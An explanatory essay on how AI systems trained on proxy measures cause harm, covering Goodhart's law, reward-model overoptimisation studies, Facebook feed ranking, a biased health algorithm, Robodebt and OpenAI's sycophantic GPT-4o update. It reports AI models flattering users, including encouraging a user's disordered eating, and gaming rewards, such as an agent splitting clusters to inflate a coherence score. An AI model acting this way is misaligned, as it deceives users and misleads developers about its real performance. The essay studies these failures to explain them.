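# Heuristic-driven AI design, rushed releases and severe harm

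## How AI systems are designed by rule of thumb and released

Developers build most modern AI systems by trial and error. They train a system, look at what it does, adjust something and train again. They rely largely on heuristics, rules of thumb that they use in place of a goal that is hard to specify or measure. For instance, a company that wants its chatbot to help people may train it to earn more thumbs-up clicks. The clicks are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. Proxies are common and good ones save a lot of work, but they can lead to severe harm when the proxy diverges from the goal, tests before release fail to reveal it, and many people already depend on the system by the time anyone notices. Severe harm means death, serious injury, abuse, wrongful loss of money or rights, and serious security breaches.

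The pattern occurs in chatbots, software that ranks social media posts, automated decisions about welfare benefits, medical algorithms and self-driving cars. This section starts with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their makers have described in some detail how they train and release them.

### Why nobody writes down the whole goal

A full specification for a chatbot would have to settle what "helpful" and "safe" mean in every conversation anyone might have with it. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, publishes a long document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses the limits of such a document. It argues that mathematics has objective criteria for success, while what counts as helpful and safe depends on context and on value judgements that people dispute. A more intelligent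 model would not resolve that dispute. The paper compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs case law because its drafters cannot foresee every case.

OpenAI also keeps changing the document. Its *Model Release Notes* record a revision on August 18, 2026, that clarified, among other things, how a model should handle a false premise in a question. In another revision on October 29, the company regrouped its guidance around five values and retired most of the detailed style rules, according to the copy of the announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

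A simple rule can reduce one kind of failure while increasing another, as an experiment from September 2026 shows. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models on 390 scenarios for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, and on 110 scenarios where the user deserved validation. It ran each model under an ordinary standing instruction and again under one that told the model to put accuracy first. The accuracy instruction reduced sycophancy in every model. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, went from failing 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios to failing 7.4%. But its failures on the validation scenarios rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 0.9% to 15.5%. All eight models got worse at validation, five of them by a statistically significant margin, and about half of the new failures were severe. A better-worded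 instruction might do less damage, but even a rule as reasonable as "be accurate" made the models worse at part of being helpful.

Developers cannot learn much from reading the model itself either. A conventional program consists of instructions that programmers can read, but a language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers whose values are set by a training algorithm. Most of these numbers are "weights", which set the strength of connections in a network. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Developers mostly have to run a model and observe its behavior to learn what it does.

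### How a language model is made

Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and some of the harmful material, and feed the rest to the model in a stage called pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model's task is to predict the next word. When its prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, and after an immense number of adjustments the developers have a "base model" with broad knowledge of language and the world. Next-word prediction is already a proxy that, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, only partly matches the real aim, a product that gives people accurate and helpful information.

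Developers then fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers written by people or other models. The next step is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. To rate a response, OpenAI combines several scores, called reward signals, for whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

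In the simplest arrangement the total reward for a response is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the response's score on one signal and each w is the weight that developers have given that signal. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If correctness carries 80% of the weight and approval 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.58. At equal weights the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery. These numbers are made up, but developers do have to choose weights, and no theory supplies the right ones. OpenAI believes that a shift in the balance between signals contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

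Developers use rules of thumb to choose the signals, to weigh them, and to decide what score is good enough. To measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI has another language model grade each answer from 1 to 7 five times, and counts a median of 6 or 7 as a pass. One could also defend passing a 5, which would raise the published compliance rate. Where no score exists, developers rely on the impressions of experienced testers. OpenAI is fairly frank about this, and wrote that implementing the Spec well "remains both an art and an active area of research".

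### What happens before and after a launch

OpenAI's May 2025 account also describes how the company decided whether to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. By then it had shipped five major updates to the model in about a year. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately, merged them into a single candidate model, and ran a series of checks on it.

Testing began with offline evaluations, which run the system on a fixed set of prompts or data before real users try it. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the company said it treated them as a proxy for how useful the model would be to users. Internal experts also spent much time talking to each candidate model in sessions they called "vibe checks". These testers knew the Model Spec well, but they ultimately judged whether the answers felt right.

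Safety evaluations were the clearest grounds for stopping a launch, but the tests that could block one covered a narrow range of risks, mostly direct harm by a malicious user. For the most advanced models, OpenAI also checked whether the release could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company attack the model to find weaknesses (red-teaming). It also tested answers to questions about suicide and health.

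If a candidate still looked promising, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old, and compared their behaviour. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two side-by-side answers people preferred, and patterns of use.

The tests that could block a release left out much of what could go wrong. OpenAI measured hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up) and deception, but used these measures more to track progress over time than to block a release. It did not treat a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch. Testers who felt that something was off could say so, but decision-makers could overrule them because of good A/B test results, as they did with the April 2025 update. This arrangement makes sense if the main danger is people misusing a well-behaved model, but it offers ordinary users much less protection when the model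 itself has learned to behave badly.

A company that has decided to launch can still limit its exposure with a staged rollout, in which it releases the model to a small share of users first and widens access only if nothing goes wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on the first day and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, which is little time to learn anything. Governments can lengthen this interval. According to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting* (2026), the Trump administration asked OpenAI to start that model with a small group of partners. The rollout in ChatGPT began about two weeks after the report. During and after a rollout, staff monitor complaints, ratings and internal signals. If they find a serious fault, they can quickly change the standing instructions that the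 model receives with every conversation, or they can carry out a rollback, which replaces the released version with the earlier one.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when it could measure them only by proxy or by testers' judgement. It has since expanded its checks in other ways. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for that model, describes alignment tests (checks on whether the model stays within its instructions and authority) that could block even internal use, a period of restricted deployment inside the company, and automatic monitoring that alerts people who can halt the work. OpenAI introduced much of this because the model was unusually capable at hacking. The card also cautions that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

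### Engineering from a specification

Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants use a different, classical method, described in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They design to a precise specification, work out systematically how each part could fail, and add backups and physical barriers against those failures. The resulting systems produce the same output whenever they get the same input. These conditions let the builders write a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim ("this control system is acceptably safe"), breaks it into smaller claims about components and operating conditions, and supports each of those with evidence such as test results or formal proofs.

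The British nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, and other industries followed. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that the important feature of a safety case is that its argument covers the system's whole life, from the first design decisions to retirement. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduce the chance of injury, and test planes not crashing is only one part of the case. By comparison, the release process that OpenAI described looks lopsided, since nearly all of the checking came after the model was finished.

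Several AI companies have taken an interest in safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for advanced AI so far argue only that the developer found nothing wrong at deployment, which would not satisfy a regulator of aircraft engines. They also warn of "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision already made.

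AI developers might not be able to produce a full safety case today even if they wanted to. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, that there is often no agreed right answer to test against, and that a business building on another company's model may not be told when the model changes. A safety case for such a system has to rely on comparison and statistics, whereas older safety cases could rely on deduction, and someone has to keep revising it.

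### Where "move fast and break things" came from

AI companies took much of their working culture from web software. Older software projects began with a detailed blueprint and passed from one specialised team to the next, an approach known as "waterfall". Kelts and Sharma (2023), in *Reconciling Agile Development With AI Safety*, explain that the industry gave it up because a mistake in the blueprint might surface only months later, and much of the work then had to be redone. Under the "Agile" methods that replaced it, a team builds a minimal working product, shows it to customers, and improves it in sprints that often last a week.

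Facebook gave this way of working its slogan, "move fast and break things". Popik's *Move fast and break things* traces the phrase to 2009, when Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, explained it to an interviewer. Many of the site's features began in hackathons, all-night sessions in which engineers built rough prototypes, according to The Week's *The stories behind 3 great business mantras*. In a 2012 letter to investors, quoted in Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?*, Zuckerberg wrote that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". In *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, a Facebook insider describes the motto as a reminder to keep taking strategic risks, as the company did when it had a good product for college students and risked it by opening the site to everybody.

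The approach was sensible for a young website. If a photo page failed to load, users were annoyed for an hour, engineers restored the old code, and everyone learned something with little harm done. The approach works only when errors are small, visible and reversible. An xkcd comic, which Popik reproduces, lists jobs from which a believer in the motto has been fired, including surgeon, pharmacist and air traffic controller. Meyer (2023) recalls in *Big Tech goes back to moving fast and breaking things* that Facebook dropped the slogan in 2014. Its replacement was "move fast with stable infrastructure", and Zuckerberg conceded in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Explains Why Facebook Doesn't 'Move Fast And Break Things' Anymore* that it did not have the same ring.

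Kelts and Sharma see merits in Agile for safety work, because frequent reviews can catch problems that waterfall would leave until late. But they think it fits AI badly. Assessing a system's impact requires knowing its final use, which keeps changing in Agile. Auditors need records that Agile teams tend not to keep. And when red-teaming exposes a weakness, a team with an end-of-week deadline is inclined to patch it rather than reconsider the design. Engineers call the extra work that such shortcuts create later technical debt. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues found 31 kinds of it in 60 studies of AI systems (*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, 2026).

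Iterative deployment is the closest thing in AI today to the old motto. It is the policy of releasing successive systems, learning from their use and correcting them. OpenAI lists it among the goals at the start of its Model Spec. People disagree sharply about its merits, but they all accept that it relies on a feedback loop, the cycle of observing a system's effects, deciding what they mean and changing the system.

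Whether a convenient heuristic leads to severe harm depends on five linked factors: proxy, testing, scale, detection and response. Developers train or steer a system using a proxy that differs from the real goal, and their tests miss the difference. Release at scale then exposes many people to the system at once, and even more if other companies have built products on the same model. The system keeps causing harm throughout the detection time, which runs from the first harm until someone able to act learns of it, and the response time, which runs from then until a fix stops the harm.

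## How a rule of thumb comes to cause harm

Most proxies start as reasonable choices. Designers notice in ordinary data that some quantity rises and falls with the thing they care about. For example, longer answers to medical questions tend to contain more of what a patient needs to know, so a score that favours length will mostly favour better answers.

A rule of thumb starts to cause trouble when training pushes a system to raise a score based on it. The system can raise the score by getting better at the real task, or by producing more of something that the score rewards but the task does not need. If the score rewards length, for example, a poor answer can at first get longer by adding useful facts, so the score and the quality rise together. Once the answer contains all the useful facts, only padding can make it longer. By then the answers also differ from the ones in which the designers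 first saw the correlation between length and quality, so nobody has evidence that it still holds.

A proxy can also fail without hard optimisation, if someone applies it to cases it never fitted. Average income describes a person on a steady salary well, but it is a poor description of someone who works half the year. Of the three historical cases later in this section, Facebook's feed ranking went wrong largely because it rewarded and spread whatever raised the score. The US health-care algorithm and Australia's Robodebt scheme used rules that had never fitted many of the people they affected.

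### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that produce this effect and often occur together.

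In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. *New paper* (2018), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with basketball. Height helps a player, but a random seven-footer would probably be worse than the best player, who in the example is 6 feet 3 inches tall.

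*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship holds over the usual range but not outside it. If raters have only compared short and middling answers, a model of their preferences may learn that longer is always better, and training then produces answers much longer than people want. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

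*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. If a teacher raises the marks in the register, the students learn no more, even if marks and learning went together before. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when other people exploit the measure for their own aims. In a story that may be legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

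The harm from optimizing a proxy depends partly on how its errors are distributed. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimizing the proxy harder keeps helping if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. The intuition is that a very high score needs an unusual cause, either an exceptionally good answer or an exceptionally large mistake by the scorer.

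### How much optimisation is too much

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured the effect in language models. They studied reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. To see when optimisation goes too far, they needed a "true" score that they could consult thousands of times. Human raters are too expensive for that, so they used the scores of a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead.

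This "gold" model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, so a larger n means harder optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score serves as the reward signal and changes the model itself. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

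R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R is the true reward measured relative to the starting model, so it starts at zero. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here, the divergence is the average, over answers from the optimised model, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is than it was under the starting model. For best-of-n, a simpler formula gives the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, so d is about 2.4.

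The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is the true reward that would be gained per unit of distance if the proxy had no errors, and β measures how quickly those errors reduce that gain.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola, αd − βd², with slope α − 2βd. The slope is zero at d = α/(2β), where the true reward peaks at α²/(4β). Beyond that point, more optimisation makes the model worse, and at twice that distance, d = α/β, the gain is gone. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reward peaks at d = 2.5, or choosing among about 1,400 answers. It returns to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers.

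Nobody samples that many, but reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its start. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is lost at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope. Their best-of-n formula passed a stricter test, predicting results up to n = 60,000 after they had chosen it using data up to n = 1,000.

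They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, and simple algebra supports them. Suppose the true reward X and the noise Z are independent and normally distributed around zero. An answer with proxy score x then has an expected true reward of

x × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the variances are equal, a proxy score of 4 predicts a true reward of 2. That is disappointing, but still better than the 1.5 that a score of 3 predicts. Noise of this kind wastes effort without ever making the model worse, so a curve that turns down needs some other cause.

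Larger proxy models and more labels both improved the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A common safeguard, which subtracts a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point, had much the same effect as stopping training early.

People may prefer answers that are not good for them, and the experiment leaves out this large source of error. A gold model that imitates raters has their weaknesses too, and so does any reward signal built from thumbs-up clicks.

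### What researchers have found since

Researchers have since found similar curves with newer training methods. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this method degrades similarly when developers push it far. *RePO* (2025) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to another such method, with a different measure of distance and with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

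Many developers now train models with rubrics, which are checklists of criteria such as "mentions when to see a doctor". Another model, the judge, marks whether each answer meets them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on medical questions and graded it every 20 steps with both the cheap judge used in training and a stronger one costing 20 times as much. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, but the training judge's score climbed to 72%, so anyone watching only that score would have seen steady progress. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

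*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines where such false progress comes from. Three stronger judges rechecked the criteria that a weak judge newly marked as satisfied during training. In medicine, the share they unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. Often the weak judge had given credit for a two-part requirement when the answer met only one part.

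With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges comparing answers without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and a more careful judge could not fix this because the checklist left out qualities that matter.

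Sometimes optimizing a proxy brings no real improvement, even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy reward based on surface features of its text. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an AI agent was assigned to improve software that groups items into clusters. It raised the coherence score by making the clusters ever finer, until the deepest levels of the hierarchy contained single items and the result was useless. Its engineers added a limit and another metric, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three usability criteria at once.

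Not every imperfect proxy behaves like this. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. But according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), their analysis also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery, depending on the conditions. The 2026 paper gives the counterexample of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the top-ranked one does no harm. An error becomes dangerous when it favours particular behaviours that training can then increase.

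There is also good evidence that rough proxies often suffice. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of judges. Two low-cost judges cut the estimated price of grading by about 99% compared with leading models, and the models trained with them finished on average 1 to 3 points behind the best result. Judges that agreed more closely with the leading models did not reliably produce better results. However, a very weak judge left the smallest model performing well below where it had started.

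More feedback helps, with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that in a simplified model the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence, or d². While K is the smaller of the two, moving the model further brings a real gain. Once K exceeds log M, the data cannot support any more, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the ceiling by only about 41%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons the predicted curve fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in some settings.

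Developers can also collect feedback on the model's latest answers and retrain the proxy on it. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance d into k rounds should add βd log k to the final reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tried four rounds on small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Over-optimisation shrank, particularly when they kept the data from all earlier rounds, but for most methods the gains faded after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

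In all these experiments, the researchers had a better judge and could see the decline. In the next three cases, the organisations either had no such check or were slow to act on what they learned.

### Facebook counts an emoji as five likes

Facebook ranks the posts in each user's feed by a score that adds up many weighted signals. In 2017 the company was trying to reverse a decline in how much people posted and talked to each other. It had recently added five emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") to the like button, and its engineers made each of them worth five likes. The engineers reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed a stronger response, and posts that drew strong responses kept people on the site. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), published in the Washington Post, describes the decision using internal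 documents.

Counting reactions alone, Facebook gave 200 angry reactions as much weight as 1,000 likes. The weight reflected how strongly people felt about a post, but Facebook treated it as a sign that they wanted more posts like it. Zuckerberg publicly suggested that users could click "angry" to show dislike, which would have brought them more of what they disliked.

Anger was the rarest reaction, with 429 million clicks a week compared with 63 billion likes. But in 2019 the company's data scientists found it much more often on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. Internal research that year also found that political figures were exploiting the reaction, a fairly clear case of adversarial Goodhart. Users had learned to game other signals too, such as comments, where a single full stop counted as 15 likes.

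A separate rule of thumb was supposed to limit the damage. When Facebook's software classed a post as harmful, it could halve the post's score. The average score was a few hundred, but nobody had set a maximum, and a few posts reached a billion. A post with a score that high could still appear at the top of the feed after its score was halved.

Facebook cut the weight of each of the five reactions to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, about three years after the rule began, it set the weight of "angry" to zero. The company acted because internal evidence had built up, including research showing that users disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. After the change, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence. They were also as active as before, which suggests that the extra weight on anger had done little for the business.

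The documents show that Facebook spread bad material more widely for three years on a service with billions of users. The harm is hard to quantify because they do not include a count of the people hurt, and the ranking used more than 10,000 other signals. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post overemphasized anger, since the weight applied to all five emojis. That is a fair point about Facebook's intentions, though a uniform weight still boosted the posts that made people angry. This case is the weakest of the three as evidence of severe harm.

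### Past spending as a measure of illness

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so many organisations use software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product that predicted how much each patient's care would cost and gave priority to those with the highest predicted costs.

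Cost was an understandable choice because insurers already had the figures in a convenient form, sick people tend to cost more, and the programmes existed partly to save money. The software also predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients. But cost reflects the care patients receive, and Black patients received less care for the same illnesses, for reasons that include poorer access and lower trust in the medical system. A Black patient cost about $1,800 a year less than a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. The software therefore underestimated the needs of patients who had gone without care.

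The study covered nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital. At the score that triggered automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. By the study's calculation, selecting equally sick patients regardless of race would have raised the Black share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. By industry estimates, tools of this general type covered about 200 million Americans a year. The study measured who lost access to extra care and did not estimate how many became sicker or died as a result.

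The patient data ran from 2013 to 2015 and the study appeared in October 2019, so the flaw had gone uncorrected for years. Outside researchers found it because they could compare the software's scores with the patients' actual health. The manufacturer confirmed the result on about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

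The software already predicted cost well, but cost was the wrong target. It would therefore have passed an accuracy test, and better predictions would not have helped. Unlike over-optimisation, this failure required no long training run or clever exploitation.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme, matched government records and did simple arithmetic. It did not use machine learning. Unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave a person's income for a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the tax records with the income that recipients had reported, and asked people to explain any differences. If someone did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be years old, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

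Averaging appealed mostly because it would save money. Staff had previously investigated such differences by hand and could ask employers for payroll records. Averaging let the department pursue far more people with far less work, and the government expected to save more than A$1 billion.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 during 13 fortnights of work, then spends 13 fortnights on benefits with no income. Their average income over the 26 fortnights is A$1,000 a fortnight.

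| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The annual total is correct, but it now looks as though the person hid A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. In a simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The person was entitled to the full A$500, but an income of A$1,000 would have reduced it to A$50. The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and the person receives a demand for A$5,850 that they don't owe.

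Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose income is steady all year. People who move on and off benefits have unsteady incomes almost by definition, so the rule worked worst for the group it was meant for.

Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, although the law required the department to use their actual fortnightly income. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Federal Court, approving a settlement in 2021, found that the government had raised about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts against some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of that. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

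The scheme ran for over four years. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and days later it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from a recipient, Deanna Amato, was invalid. It announced refunds in 2020.

### Why most proxies do no such damage

Proxies can cause harm, but many are useful, and nobody knows how to run a large organisation without them. Schools rely on exam marks and doctors on blood pressure. Cost data is suitable for planning a hospital's budget, and averaging is a harmless way to describe a year's pay. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) accepts that every metric is a proxy, and recommends using several at once together with accounts from the people affected.

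The first difference here was how much harm a mistake could do. A music service that assumes people like the songs they finish will occasionally play somebody a bad song. The health-care software influenced who received medical help, and Robodebt demanded money from people who often had very little.

Scale made these mistakes worse. A caseworker who misreads one person's income makes one error, and the next caseworker may well get it right, but even simple software repeats its error for everyone in the same position. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reviewed more than 200 incidents and concluded that the risk of harm had so far correlated only weakly with a system's capabilities. The sample came from press reports, which favour striking stories, but Robodebt fits the pattern.

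The problem also didn't show up in the routine numbers. Facebook saw engagement rise, and the health-care software predicted costs accurately. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 public failures of automated systems and found that monitoring had missed 53% of them. The sample is small, was classified by one researcher, and leaves out failures that nobody has discovered yet. A check against the real goal can be simple. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the software's scores with patients' illnesses, and checking a handful of payslips would have exposed the averaging error.

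The figures the organisations tracked barely reflected the harm people suffered. A patient who never got to see a doctor looked healthy because they generated no bill. Robodebt's managers measured savings, so they counted a false debt as a success if somebody paid it.

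## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. When a user jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, the model replied that it "has potential". When another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement to go hungry, ChatGPT gave it, according to a Bloomberg report retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. A week after the release, OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

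Like the organisations in the earlier cases, OpenAI was watching metrics that looked good. But it then published its own account of what went wrong, and journalists later got a fuller and partly different account from its staff.

### What went into the update

OpenAI had been working on several improvements at once, including better use of user feedback, fresher data, and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer.

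Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, while the new signal sometimes favoured agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and gave no weights or scores, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings carry a share w of the total weight, the rewards are

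honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two are equal when 0.7w = 0.3, so w is about 43%. Above that, training favours flattery. Suppose ratings start with 20% of the weight and each of three changes adds another 10 percentage points.

| Changes included | Weight on ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
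| Any one | 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Any two | 40% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| All three | 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When a team tests the changes one at a time, the honest answer wins in every test, and the problem appears only in the merged model. This example is simplified, since memory and fresher data do not literally shift a weight, but it shows how changes that look harmless can add up.

The tipping point also depends on the subject. If the honest answer scores higher by a on the main signal and the flattering one scores higher by b on ratings, the flattering answer has the higher total once w exceeds a/(a + b). In the example, a is 0.3 and b is 0.4. For feedback on a poem or a plan to leave one's job, the main signal may barely distinguish a frank answer from a kind one. If a is only 0.1 and b stays at 0.4, the tipping point falls to 20%. A model could therefore start to flatter users in personal conversations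 without getting worse at mathematics.

OpenAI put more of the blame on user feedback in its other explanations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that staff who examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

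User ratings may explain why GPT-4o suddenly became more sycophantic, but not why it was sycophantic in the first place. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before any training on people's preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test of personal advice, for instance, OLMo 3's score rose from 52.9% before fine-tuning to 83.9% after it, and to 87.9% after preference training.

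Yang and colleagues argue that developers, who choose the example answers, may bear more of the responsibility than users who like flattery. The argument seems right but limited. None of the three models learned from the clicks of hundreds of millions of users, and later training sometimes mattered a lot. OLMo 3 sided with the user's stated opinion in 79.6% of cases after fine-tuning and in 93.5% once training was finished. OpenAI's updates also involve new fine-tuning, so the example answers may have contributed to the April problem too.

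### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, including most of the behavioural ones, looked good. OpenAI later judged that they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. A model can flatter users and still answer mathematics and coding questions correctly.

The A/B test was even more encouraging. Engineers had produced many candidate versions and picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety to try on users. One, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI. Some colleagues had asked Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, why it mattered whether people used the product when he urged the company to track usage closely in 2023.

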